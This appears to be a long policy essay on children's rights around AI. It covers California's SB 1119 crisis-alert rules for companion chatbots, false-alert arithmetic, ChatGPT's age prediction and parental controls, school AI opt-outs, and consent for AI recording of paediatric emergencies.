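California's governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* announced that the bill had passed both chambers almost unanimously. The press release states as fact that Adam's death was due to "coaching by ChatGPT", which is an allegation in his parents' lawsuit.

The law applies to operators of companion chatbots that admit users under 18, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a referral to a crisis service in any case. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

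- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that the parent is being notified;
- give the child streamlined access to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, or an equivalent.

Because the law requires at least one of these measures, an operator could comply by offering a direct connection to the crisis line and never telling a parent. The press release makes the law sound stricter by listing notice to a parent among the bill's requirements. The law is closer to the clinicians' practice than OpenAI's help articles are, because it makes an exception for unsafe homes and requires that the child be told about the alert. Children with linked accounts must also be clearly warned in advance that a parent may be notified.

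Lawmakers raised the threshold for notifying parents as the bill progressed. An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version that required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a "substantial risk" that the child might suffer a covered harm. Covered harms in the final law include financial loss and invasion of privacy, so under that definition the earlier wording would have covered far more than suicide. The threshold is now a credible and imminent threat, so operators can choose not to tell a parent about a teenager who has dark thoughts but no plan, which is roughly where a therapist would draw the line.

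If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with the chatbot, a separate section requires it to notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so, and to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This section does not require a linked account or repeat the exception for unsafe homes. A girl who survives an attempt and is still afraid of her father could therefore lose a protection she had before the attempt. The section also preserves any right parents have under California's privacy law to request a child's personal information, so her words may not stay private even though the alert omits them.

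The law makes the operator judge whether home is safe but doesn't specify how. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can sue. An operator might choose the crisis line every time to avoid deciding whether a parent is dangerous. That would protect Amara but fail a teenager with a kind mother down the hall, especially if the teenager never presses the button.

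China's duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact is stricter, because a provider can't meet it by offering a crisis line instead.

### How many alerts would be false

Even a good detection system would send most of its alerts to parents whose children are not in danger, because danger is rare. Suppose a company monitors 1,000,000 teenagers' accounts, and 1 in 1,000 of those teenagers is in serious danger during a given period. If the system detects 70% of those in danger and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it will correctly flag 700 teenagers and wrongly flag 4,995.

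It would send 700 correct alerts (70% of 1,000) and 4,995 false ones (0.5% of 999,000), and miss 300 teenagers. About 12% of its 5,695 alerts would be correct. A parent who received one would have good reason to check on her daughter, but not to assume the alert was correct.

These are invented numbers, since OpenAI has not published how often its alerts are right. They show what happens when the company changes how strong the signs of danger must be before it sends an alert:

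| Threshold | In danger and detected | In danger and missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: detects 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 500 | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| Middle: detects 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 700 | 300 | 4,995 | 12% |
| Loose: detects 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold finds more teenagers, but each step down adds more false alerts per teenager found. Going from strict to middle finds 200 more teenagers and adds about 20 false alerts for each, while going from middle to loose finds another 200 and adds about 75 for each. A company can reduce missed cases and false alerts at the same time only by using a better detector or gathering better evidence, for example by asking the teenager whether she is safe.

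The acceptable number of false alerts depends on how much harm they do. Most parents would accept 20 awkward conversations, and perhaps 75, to prevent one death. But an alert does not always prevent a death, and a false one can cause worse than embarrassment. If one in 50 of the alerts in the middle row reached a parent who responded with violence, 114 teenagers would suffer it, most of whom had not been in danger before the alert. As with the English refusals of blood, a small chance of death should not be enough by itself to override a teenager's refusal, because otherwise a company could justify alerting parents about almost anyone.

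Human review can greatly reduce the number of false alerts parents receive. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 90% of the false alerts in the middle row and wrongly dismiss 5% of the true ones. Parents would then receive 665 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so more than half would be correct, but another 35 teenagers would be missed. Reviewers would have to examine 5,695 cases, and 4,995 of those teenagers would have a stranger read their private messages when they were in no danger. The 15-year-old asked the chatbot to tell no one, so even a review goes against her wishes, though far less seriously than an alert to her mother would.

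A company might wait for an account to build up a history because its alerts would then be more accurate. Among 10,000 teenagers who have discussed suicide for weeks, perhaps 1 in 20 is in serious danger. The same detector would find 350 of those 500 and wrongly flag only about 48 of the others, so nearly nine alerts in ten would be correct. If the Institute is right about what triggers OpenAI's alerts, this may be the reason. But such a system would miss somebody who mentions suicide for the first time on the night she intends to act. A history should therefore lower the threshold for an alert but not be required for one, so that an explicit plan for tonight reaches a reviewer from any account.

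### Answering "don't tell anyone"

The chatbot should never promise the 15-year-old secrecy. It can say that it is glad she wrote this, that her mother won't see most of what she types, and that people at the company may contact someone if her life seems to be in danger. The company should have explained these limits on her privacy when she linked her account, in words a 13-year-old can follow. A few teenagers will stop typing when they read this, which is a real loss, so the reply should put the crisis line first to make sure they see it before they close the app.

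Then the chatbot should ask whether she is safe right now and whether there is an adult she could bear to tell. An aunt or a school counsellor will do if she can't face her mother. What the company does next depends on her answers:

| What the company knows | Whom it should contact | What it should tell her |
|---|---|---|
| She has thoughts of suicide but no plan, and says she is safe | Nobody yet | How to reach a counsellor, and how she might tell an adult she trusts |
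| She appears to be in imminent danger, and nothing suggests that home is unsafe | The linked parent | That it is alerting her mother, why, and what the alert contains |
| She appears to be in imminent danger and is afraid of the linked parent | A crisis counsellor, or another adult she has chosen | Who will contact her, and that her parent has not been told |
| She appears to be in imminent danger and has no linked account | A crisis counsellor, or emergency services if the company can locate her | Who is trying to reach her |
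| She describes a plan, then says it was a joke | A reviewer, who reads the whole conversation | That it takes what she wrote seriously, and where to get help |

The company should not make the decision to alert her mother depend on whether the teenager has capacity. A court that overrides a competent teenager first hears her and tests the evidence, and nobody can do that within an hour by reading a chat. A suicidal crisis may also impair her judgement for a night but not a week later. The stronger justification for an alert is that death is irreversible, whereas she can recover from her mother knowing, at least if home is safe. This does not apply to low moods or risky friendships, so the company should not use an alert system built for suicide to report them.

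Telling her about the alert carries a risk that a clinician can manage better than software can. A psychologist can stay with her until her mother arrives, but a girl alone in her room might act sooner if she learns that her mother is about to find out. California's law requires that the child be notified but doesn't set a time. The safest order is probably to send the alert first and tell her within a minute or two, while connecting her to a counsellor. The company also needs someone else to contact if a parent doesn't open the message, as may happen with an email sent at one in the morning.

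The teenager should also be able to choose a second contact before any crisis, as adults can with Trusted Contact. If she has named her aunt, she has already agreed that the company may tell somebody, so alerting the aunt overrides much less of her refusal. The company could also give the aunt more useful information than a label such as "self-harm concern". The aunt needs to know when the teenager sent the message and how urgent the reviewer thought it was, but she does not need to read it.

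## Refusing age checks and parental controls

Suppose a girl who will turn 18 in two months is using ChatGPT to help with a crime novel. She gave her real date of birth, so she has the teenage version, which is cautious about graphic violence. Her mother has linked their accounts and set the app to shut down at ten every night. The girl is in no danger. She objects to the company treating her like a 13-year-old and to her mother deciding when she may write.

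She can end her mother's control whenever she likes, but she has to stay on the teenage version until her birthday, because the version depends only on age and she gave hers truthfully.

### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI announced age prediction, which looks for accounts that probably belong to minors, whatever age their owners gave. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. Its help article *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. If the system is unsure or has too little information, OpenAI applies the teenage version.

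OpenAI's prediction of a user's age can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. OpenAI then emails the person an invitation to verify their age with Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. If Persona confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI restores the adult version and stops predicting their age.

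Anyone who would rather not send a selfie can stay in the teenage version. This is a reasonable way to treat a refusal, because the person keeps the product and loses only the adult features. Refusing the age prediction itself is harder. A user can object by email or, where verification is available, verify their age with Persona, which is more intrusive than the prediction. Neither route helps a 17-year-old leave the teenage version, because the system has classified her correctly.

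The age prediction never moved the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts to the teenage version, even after testers who had registered as 19-year-olds said they were 13. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework.

A week may be too short for a system that considers how long an account has existed, and adults imitating children may not behave much like them. But a user who says she is 13 gives the company good reason to be unsure, and OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer version when it is unsure. She might be joking or writing dialogue, so the company could ask her once whether she meant it. If she says yes or doesn't answer, it could apply the teenage version until she proves she is an adult.

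### Two errors and who bears them

When an age check mistakes an adult for a minor, she loses features and has to show a company her face or passport to get them back. This is worst for adults who look young or have no ID. A minor mistaken for an adult loses the content safeguards, may see personalised advertising, and has no linked parent for OpenAI to alert in a crisis.

An adult whom an age check mistakes for a minor will probably notice and complain, but a 13-year-old who wanted an adult account has no reason to report being mistaken for an adult. A company that judges its system by the number of appeals will therefore miss the minors it has classified as adults.

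OpenAI's help article gives no error rate, but invented numbers can show the trade-off. Suppose 1,000,000 accounts are registered to adults, but 5% belong to minors. A system that detects 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would move 40,000 minors and 47,500 adults to the teenage version, and miss 10,000 minors. If the company set the system to flag fewer accounts, so that it detected 50% of the minors and wrongly flagged 1% of the adults, it would move only 9,500 adults but leave 25,000 minors with adult accounts.

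OpenAI's choice to risk mistaking more adults for minors seems right for a chatbot, provided that those adults can easily correct the mistake. In its January announcement, OpenAI promised wrongly classified users a fast, simple way to do so at any time. Its current help article still promises this to adults reclassified by an updated prediction, but says that for others the availability of verification varies by account.

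Better technology would reduce both errors without eliminating them. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) compares the main methods. Software that estimates age from a face can't reliably tell whether someone is just above or just below the age limit, so it has to turn away anyone who isn't clearly older. Government IDs are accurate, but many people, especially minors, don't have one. Predictions from behaviour work better as a backup, because they reveal nothing about a new user. The paper concludes that no system could keep every minor out without also blocking large numbers of adults.

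Age checks also affect people whose age the system gets right. The review *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) lists discrimination, exclusion, and the loss of privacy and anonymity for all users among the side effects. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell these checks, replies that reusable digital IDs can already prove a person's age while protecting privacy. Rescorla and colleagues agree that more private designs exist, including cryptographic proofs that show someone is old enough without revealing who they are, but found that companies had not deployed them widely.

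The harm from an error also depends on what the check controls. A 19-year-old whom ChatGPT mistakes for 17 can still use it for nearly everything, but she would lose all access to a service that bars everyone under 18. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia. If even 1% of those decisions were wrong, more than 7,500 people who were old enough would have lost their accounts.

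### What a teenager can change

While the girl's account is linked to her mother's, OpenAI divides control between them as follows:

- **The teenager** can end the link at any time. She can see which settings are on or off, and if her mother leaves the Health feature on, she chooses which sources of health data to connect.
- **Only the parent** can change saved memories, voice, image generation, access to Health, some web-browsing tools, and whether OpenAI may use the girl's conversations to improve its models. The parent also decides whether new chats start in study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, and sets two schedules. During Study Hours, new chats start in study mode, and during Quiet Hours the app is unavailable.
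- **Neither** can turn the teenage account into an adult one. The parent can't read the girl's conversations.

The teenage novelist can't switch off the filter for sensitive content, but a linked parent may be able to, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*. Other protections for teenagers will remain even if the parent does. To have the filter relaxed before she turns 18, she has to keep her account linked to her mother's and persuade her mother to change the setting.

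The rule about training is harder to justify. OpenAI uses teenagers' conversations to improve its models by default. An unlinked teenager can opt out, but a linked one can't change the setting, so if her mother leaves it on, linking takes away a refusal she could otherwise have made alone. Parental controls should never remove that choice, because a mother doesn't need a company to keep training on her daughter's messages in order to protect her. Either of them should be able to switch training off.

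If the girl unlinks her account, OpenAI tells her mother, who loses control of all these settings and the safety notifications. If her mother had blocked Health, the girl can use it again, but she has to reconnect her data. She can also set her own Study Hours and Quiet Hours. The teenage version and its filter stay in place.

For a 17-year-old, this is a good arrangement. She can refuse her mother's supervision openly, her mother finds out and can talk to her about it, and the company's own safeguards apply either way. But a 13-year-old can unlink just as easily, which gives her parents much less time to guide her than most families would expect. The right to unlink is also little use to a teenager whose parents will take her phone away when the notice arrives.

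### Leaving Study Hours

Using teenagers' accounts, the Institute's testers could leave Study Hours set by a parent without unlinking their accounts from the parent's. ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. Even during Study Hours on a 13-year-old's account, it offered the answer outright in 43% of its responses to homework requests. The testers also found a way around Quiet Hours.

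OpenAI says that offering an answer gives teenagers agency over how they learn. It accurately says in its help article that Study Hours do not block access to ChatGPT. The Institute calls the feature "a default, not a lock" and wants OpenAI to enforce the parent's schedule. Study Hours work as OpenAI describes them, but a parent who has just chosen the hours would probably expect them to be enforced.

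Whether leaving a restricted mode counts as a failure should depend on what the restriction is for and whether both parent and child know about the exit. A 17-year-old who skips study mode's hints because she already understands the method is making a reasonable decision, and the worst likely result is a poorly learned topic. She should be able to leave through a clearly labelled button, and her mother should know about the button when setting the hours. An exit that only the teenager knows about is worse for both, because the mother relies on a limit that doesn't exist and the teenager learns to avoid an argument she might have won.

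OpenAI tells parents that the app will be unavailable during Quiet Hours. If a 17-year-old can get around them, the control has failed, even when she is right that a ten o'clock start is too early. She can already refuse openly by unlinking her account from her parent's.

Stricter restrictions might not keep teenagers away from AI for long. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's research, 44% of teenage AI users had had a tool blocked or banned, and 59% of those teenagers had got around it. Many parents never set controls at all. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, say social media has shown that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

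### What parents and teenagers want

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. The researchers used a language model to invent exchanges between children and a chatbot, and chose 12 that a separate group of four parents had found realistic but disagreed about. Each of the 24 parents reviewed as many of these as they could in 45 minutes. In one exchange, a child asks how to get onto a site the school has blocked. In others, a child wants a cruel joke to use on a schoolmate, or tells the chatbot "I love you".

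The parents often worried more about the child's question than the chatbot's answer. Twenty thought at least one question might show a harmful intention. Most did not want the chatbot simply to refuse. Nineteen wanted it to correct the child's understanding, for instance by explaining why a request was a problem. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and 16 wanted it to refer some matters to parents or other people.

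Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity. Thirteen wanted access to full transcripts, and eight wanted summaries. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often, and some expected to monitor less as their children grew up. Only a few raised concerns about children's privacy, and some said safety should come first.

ChatGPT's controls offer these parents much less than they asked for, since its alerts cover only serious concerns and don't include a transcript. This gap alone doesn't mean OpenAI should give them everything they wanted. The parents were responding to examples chosen to divide opinion, which may have made them want more oversight than they would in ordinary life, and Driscoll and colleagues interviewed no children. The researchers propose making privacy the default and having parents state the purpose and length of any closer monitoring. For example, after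 an alert about a threat to a classmate, a mother might receive summaries for two weeks, with her son's knowledge, and then go back to seeing nothing.

Woodley, See and colleagues (2025) point out in *Australian Teen Voices on Age Verification and Age Assurance Measures* that there is less evidence about what teenagers want. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, showed 45 teenagers and parents illustrated versions of 15 proposals for online safety. Its staff members Bhatia and Luria (2026) describe the results in *Congress' Child Safety Bills Sound Good. Families Suggest They Won't Work*. Teenagers and parents alike overwhelmingly disliked taking a selfie to prove their age, and one teenager would have assumed the request was a scam. Parents wanted to decide which apps their teenagers could use based on maturity and trust, but many found it burdensome to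 approve every new contact.

CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology study reveals gaps in child-safety policies* reports that the teenagers accepted parental oversight of major steps, such as downloading a new social media app. They objected to parents deleting a teenager's posts or apps without consent, and to strict curfews enforced by an app, though they found reminders and limits led by parents helpful. The novelist might likewise agree with her mother to stop at ten on school nights but resent an app that shuts down in the middle of a chapter.

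The center opposes several age-verification bills that its research is relevant to, and its sample of 45 people can't represent all families. But its results fit an argument in earlier research, cited by Saha and colleagues, that restrictive controls undermine young people's autonomy and their trust in the adults who impose them.

### The UK Children's Code

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets detailed rules on children's privacy settings and monitoring by parents in its Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code. The code has applied in full since September 2021 and covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company intended them for adults. Three of its 15 standards are directly relevant to the 17-year-old's case.

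The first is privacy by default. A service must start with its most private settings unless the company has a compelling reason not to, taking the child's best interests into account. A child who does nothing has, in effect, refused to share more than the service needs. But on new American teenage ChatGPT accounts, the Institute's testers found the settings for memory, personalised marketing and personalised advertising switched on, although they saw no advertisements on the 13-year-olds' free accounts they checked. OpenAI may use different defaults in Britain.

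Under the code, companies also should not nudge children into giving unnecessary personal data or weakening their privacy protections. A screen with a large, bright "Yes" and a faint "Not now" would break this rule, and so would one that reappears every evening until the child agrees.

Under the code, if a service lets a parent monitor a child's activity or location, the child must see an obvious sign while it is happening. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. For a chatbot that sent parents weekly summaries, the sign could be an icon beside the text box that opens a copy of the last summary. The child would then know, before typing, what the parent sees, but the code does not give the child a right to stop the monitoring.

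Under the code, a company can either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risks or give all users the protections meant for children. Livingstone (2023), in *How can we make the internet safe for children in practice*, similarly asks whether society should make companies redesign their services or redesign how people gain access to them. Protecting everyone seems the easy choice for privacy settings, because most adults lose little if a chatbot asks before it remembers them, and the company doesn't need to know who is 17. Universal protection is harder to defend for fiction, because every adult novelist would get the filter meant for teenagers.

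### Fixed ages, graded permissions or individual judgement

Where age has to matter, most laws and products set a fixed cutoff. A 1998 American privacy law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and ChatGPT's minimum age is also 13. China requires a guardian's consent for under-14s to use human-like AI services. Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and ChatGPT's teenage version is for users under 18. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives, said in SafeToNet Foundation's *The Extraordinary Paradox with Professor Sonia Livingstone OBE* (2019) that the choice of 13 may not have rested on much evidence, although psychologists generally see 12 or 13 as a turning point.

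A fixed age limit gives certainty. A teenager knows when she will gain a permission, and no one can make her prove that she is mature enough. A company can't persuade a lonely 15-year-old that she is special enough to skip the rule. An age limit also requires relatively little personal information, because the company only has to know whether she has reached it. But it fits development badly, since nobody changes much overnight. Livingstone and Sylwander (2025), in *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures*, criticise "blunt age thresholds" for similar reasons. ChatGPT's teenage version treats everyone from 13 to 17 as one group, and the Institute detected no meaningful difference between its answers at 13 and at 17.

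An age limit that excludes younger children needs more justification than one that changes their settings. The 5Rights Foundation (2026) argues that children have no right to any particular digital product but have rights to take part in social and cultural life. Being kept off most of the services their friends use might threaten those rights, though losing one chatbot rarely would.

**Graded permissions fit development better.** They apply the UN Convention's principle of evolving capacities. *Principle 4*, a guide to designing for children's rights, extends that principle to digital products. Graded permissions also match the evidence that understanding matures before self-control. But they require a company to know a child's age more precisely. Estimating age from faces is unreliable near every age threshold, and few 13-year-olds have ID to prove that they aren't 12. However, each mistake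 matters less when neighbouring age groups have similar permissions. A 12-year-old treated as 13 gains a few choices slightly early, while one treated as 18 loses every protection.

**Individual assessment could be fairest to the 17-year-old**, who may be more responsible than many adults. The company couldn't judge her maturity reliably even if it studied her private conversations. Her mother could judge it without giving the company any data, which is roughly what the families in the American study wanted. But a controlling parent might never find a daughter mature enough. In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Zhao warns against assuming that children have little agency, which constrains their development, and against assuming that they have full capacity, which overlooks their vulnerability.

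A sensible product would combine fixed lines, graded defaults and parental adjustments. Fixed lines suit the few things that should stay blocked even if a minor agrees to them, such as sexual role-play. Graded defaults suit most other settings, and parents can adjust them for a particular child, within limits.

### A graded scheme for ages 10, 13 and 16

Suppose a company makes a general chatbot for families, and the same girl uses it from the age of 10. Her permissions might change as follows:

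| Decision | At 10 | At 13 | At 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using her chats for training | Off; needs her yes and a parent's | Off; needs her yes and a parent's | Off; she decides |
| Study mode | Parent sets it; she can ask for a change | Parent sets it; she can leave, and the parent sees that she did | She sets it |
| Night-time limit | Parent sets it | Parent sets it after seeing the times she proposes | She sets it; a parent can suggest a time |
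| Violence in stories | Mild only | Moderate; a parent can make it stricter | She chooses, up to a fixed limit |
| What a parent sees routinely | Time spent and broad topics | Time spent | Nothing |
| Ending the parental link | Only with a parent | She can, after a week's notice to the parent | She can at once, and the parent is told |
| Sexual or romantic role-play | Off | Off | Off |

A child's refusal to let her data be used for AI training is final at every age, because she loses nothing by refusing. Her consent gains weight only gradually as she gets older. At 10, she can't end her mother's supervision, but an icon shows her what her mother sees. At 13, she can end it with a week's notice, which gives them time to talk first. If she says she is afraid of her mother, the company should put her in touch with a counsellor before it sends any notice.

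The girl should get the new permissions on her birthday unless her mother postpones one. Her mother could do that for up to six months at a time by choosing a reason that the girl can read. If new permissions instead required a parent's approval, a parent who forgot about the settings would leave a 16-year-old with a 10-year-old's permissions. A postponement should not take away her right to refuse training or, once she is 16, to end the link.

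The company could learn her age group from the parent who sets up the account. Rescorla and colleagues expect a parent's consent or declaration to be the most practical method in many cases for users under 18, although it is hard to verify that the adult is the parent. A child who signs up alone could state her age, and the company would ask for proof only if she claimed to be an adult. Some 12-year-olds would say they were 16. They would then control their own bedtime and see more violent stories, which is a real drawback, but they would have less reason to claim to be 18.

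Under this scheme the novelist could write after ten and choose a less cautious setting for her fight scenes without leaving the teenage version. She would still have to wait two months to exceed its fixed limit on violence. If she objected, the company should show her the rule and the date it stops applying to her. It should not ask for a selfie, which could only confirm that she is 17.

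## Refusing AI that a school or hospital has chosen

A teenager who dislikes the way ChatGPT treats people her age can stop using it, but a child may have no obvious way to object to an AI system that her school or hospital has already chosen. A pupil can't easily leave an AI tool when her teacher sets a lesson in it, and a three-year-old whom doctors are resuscitating does not know that the hospital is filming her.

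### Children who declined to use AI

Some children refuse AI at school when they get the chance. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights organisation, ran three days of workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11 in two state-funded schools. The children explored tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E, and many were learning about generative AI for the first time.

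The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) reports that some children chose not to use generative AI after learning how much energy and water it consumes. Others turned against it because the results did not reflect who they were. Children of colour in particular were often frustrated or upset that the tools did not produce pictures that looked like them.

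The children strongly preferred physical art materials for creative work. Digital Watch's *WS #376 Elevating Childrens Voices in AI Design* (2025), a summary of a conference session on the research, reports that they described art as "actually real" but could not say the same of AI art because the computer had made it. A child quoted in Children's Parliament's *Generative A.I Use and Children's Rights* (2025) was more forgiving and thought the AI only took your own idea out of your head and put it on paper.

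The Institute's briefing does not give the number of children who declined. Refusing was also easy in the workshops, because they were not ordinary graded lessons and the children had other materials to use. The workshops show that 9- to 11-year-olds can have their own reasons for refusing AI, but not how many would refuse in a normal class. Whether children refuse probably depends a good deal on what adults tell them first. In *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026), a study of 6- to 12-year-olds, children who could see how much AI consumed limited their own use and debated whether particular questions were worth the resources.

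A teacher's response to these refusals should depend on the child's reason. If a girl gives up because the image generator keeps drawing her with the wrong skin colour, the school should excuse her, report the fault and consider dropping the tool, because it will do the same to other children. If a boy objects to the electricity the tool uses, he may be overestimating how much one picture takes. His teacher can correct him, but he may still object once he has the right figure.

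### Who can opt out

American rules mostly give parents, rather than students, the right to refuse school AI. Oklahoma's new law lets a parent or guardian opt a student out of AI tools without academic penalty, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. A 15-year-old there who objects to an AI tutor has to persuade a parent to opt her out.

California's SB 1128, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, is narrower still. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1128* (2026), from the 2027–28 school year schools may not require kindergarten pupils to take a school device home, with exceptions for special education plans, emergencies that keep pupils out of class, and independent study. Schools may still require kindergarten pupils to use a tablet in class, along with any AI tool on it, and may send older pupils home with laptops. An Associated Press story in Education Week, *New California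 Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot Risks* (2026), states in its subheading that the state's new laws will "let families opt out of school laptops". If the subheading refers to SB 1128, it greatly overstates what the law does.

Other proposals differ in who can refuse and what the pupil gets instead. An amendment in the Florida Senate (2026) would require public schools to offer another activity when a parent opts out. Florida's draft rules from July would let parents decide about each tool separately (The Capitolist, 2026). *The Students First Act* (2026) gives pupils the right to refuse. It was published by AASA, the American school superintendents' association, and seems to be a model bill rather than any state's law.

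| Rule | Who can refuse | What the pupil gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma's AI law | Parent or guardian | No academic penalty |
| Florida Senate amendment | Parent | An activity that meets a comparable requirement, without penalty |
| Florida draft rules | Parent, tool by tool | Information on alternatives without AI |
| California's SB 1128 | Not specified; the school may not insist | The kindergarten pupil leaves the device at school |
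| *The Students First Act* | High school student | An alternative assignment |

New York State Senate bill *S. 10685* would reverse the default by requiring caregivers to opt in before a school issues a child a device. It would also prohibit homework that requires the internet up to grade eight.

Some districts have removed the choice. New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest, adopted AI moratoriums in September 2026, according to Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a campaign for stricter rules. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles ban covers the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policies. A ban means no pupil has to refuse, but it also takes away a tool that some wanted. In the Turing Institute's British survey, 53% of children with additional learning needs reported always using generative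 AI to help express thoughts they found hard to communicate, compared with 20% of other children.

An opt-out that only parents can use does little for a girl whose parents are too busy to read letters from school, or whose parents like the tool more than she does. If the school already has an alternative for children whose parents opt out, letting her ask for it herself adds very little work.

### What an equal alternative needs

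Suppose a class of ten-year-olds is writing stories about a Viking village and illustrating them with an image generator, and one girl refuses to use it. Her alternative should teach the same lesson. If the purpose is to plan a picture that fits the story, she can paint one. If it is to learn how image generators respond to instructions, painting won't teach her that. She could instead study pictures the teacher has already generated, predict how a change of wording would alter them, and explain what the software got wrong. None of her work would go to the generator's company, and nobody would generate an extra picture for her.

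A pupil who refuses to use AI should not lose marks for it. If she paints a longship by hand, it may look clumsier than a generated one and take three times as long, so the teacher should give her enough time and mark her choice of scene rather than the polish. A pupil who refuses an AI tutor also loses quick feedback, which is easy to overlook. She may wait days to learn that a sum is wrong, while a classmate using the tutor finds out in seconds. An equal alternative would need someone to check her answers in the same lesson.

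Being singled out is harder to prevent. A child who has to explain herself in front of the class, or work alone in the corridor, will probably give in next time. The teacher can offer everyone the task with or without AI before the lesson begins, and not ask for reasons. Judging by the Scottish workshops, many children would choose paint over AI.

An equal alternative also spares the teacher from judging whether a refusal is sincere. A boy may refuse an AI tutor because it makes him show his working, but say he is worried about the planet. If the paper version also makes him show his working, he gains nothing by pretending.

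### What schools may rightly compel

Schools make children do many things they dislike, and are mostly right to. A nine-year-old who hates fractions still has to learn them, because she can't yet judge how much she will need them. Education is her right, and adults have a duty to secure it even when she objects. A teacher also could not manage 30 pupils if each could reject the textbook. On this view, an AI tutor is another piece of classroom equipment, and a pupil has no more right to refuse it than to refuse the textbook.

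Holmes (2025), in *AI, education, and children's rights*, considers the argument that teachers have always made the decisions and children have done as they are told. He replies that teachers base decisions on what they know about each child, while AI systems base them on averages, and that one system can affect many thousands of children, while a teacher affects 30 or 40. This reply is only partly convincing, because schools may require textbooks, which are also written for an average child and used by thousands.

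A school's authority over a pupil arguably comes from her interest in learning, so the school can require a product only as far as she needs it to learn. It can insist on a protractor, which is hard to replace and collects no data. An AI tutor that stores her mistakes on a company's servers takes data that the lesson does not require. Holmes argued in November 2025 that there was no independent evidence at scale that AI improved education. A school has a stronger case for insisting on a tool if it has good evidence that the tool works and a contract that stops the supplier using pupils' data for other purposes. Even then, it should offer an alternative if one would teach her equally well.

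Schools have the strongest case for compelling a pupil to take part when the lesson is about AI. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker 2026 State AI in Education Bills* (2026) records that Utah requires a digital skills course in grade 7 or 8 that includes AI literacy. A pupil should not be able to opt out of learning how chatbots make mistakes, since she will encounter chatbots anyway. But she can learn this from printed conversations without typing anything into a chatbot.

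### Recording a three-year-old in an emergency

Suppose a three-year-old has stopped breathing, and cameras and microphones record the team resuscitating her so that an AI system can log each procedure. If she is conscious enough to push at the oxygen mask, she is resisting the mask. The team can't find out whether she minds the recording, and they shouldn't delay treatment to ask her parents.

De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is in the Room?*, examine such systems from Geneva, where several of them work in the university hospitals. Theirs is a position paper, for which they did not survey or interview anyone. They draw instead on earlier research with parents and staff, much of it about newborns or adults and about video without AI:

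- Some parents found live video of their child's care reassuring, but the same research identified risks of anxiety, renewed trauma and a sense of losing control.
- Staff generally accepted recording if the data was secure, though some feared that managers would later judge decisions they had made in seconds.
- About half of the physicians in one survey opposed recording clinical encounters, citing fears of being sued.

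De Masi and colleagues found almost nothing about how child patients themselves feel later. They also warn that people may behave differently when they are recorded. In one study, staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when they knew someone was observing them and 1.48 times when nobody was. A model trained on filmed emergencies may therefore learn how staff behave in front of a camera.

A single recording can serve as documentation, help the team discuss what went wrong, train new staff, measure the hospital's performance and develop software. De Masi and colleagues argue that permission for one use should not carry over to the others. They propose that the hospital start recording on its own authority and send the family a digital form within 48 hours. The form would explain each use, and parents could allow or refuse each separately and change their minds later. Until they agreed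 to a use, the most restrictive setting would apply.

De Masi and colleagues would also leave control of the footage with the clinicians who appear in it, while giving families a way to see it. Managers, software developers and outside companies would get the footage only with separate consent. The bodies that govern these systems should include parents, specialists in paediatric ethics and, where appropriate, young people. De Masi and colleagues want retention policies to allow for lifelong consequences, but do not say how many years footage should be kept.

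The defaults matter most in this plan because many parents will not answer. Two days after a resuscitation, a child may still be in intensive care or may have died, and a form about algorithm development could seem grotesque. The hospital should let a nurse who knows the family delay the form. It should also delete the footage after a fixed period, perhaps three months, unless someone has agreed to a further use or a complaint or legal duty requires the hospital to keep it. Otherwise, "restricted" footage could stay on a server indefinitely.

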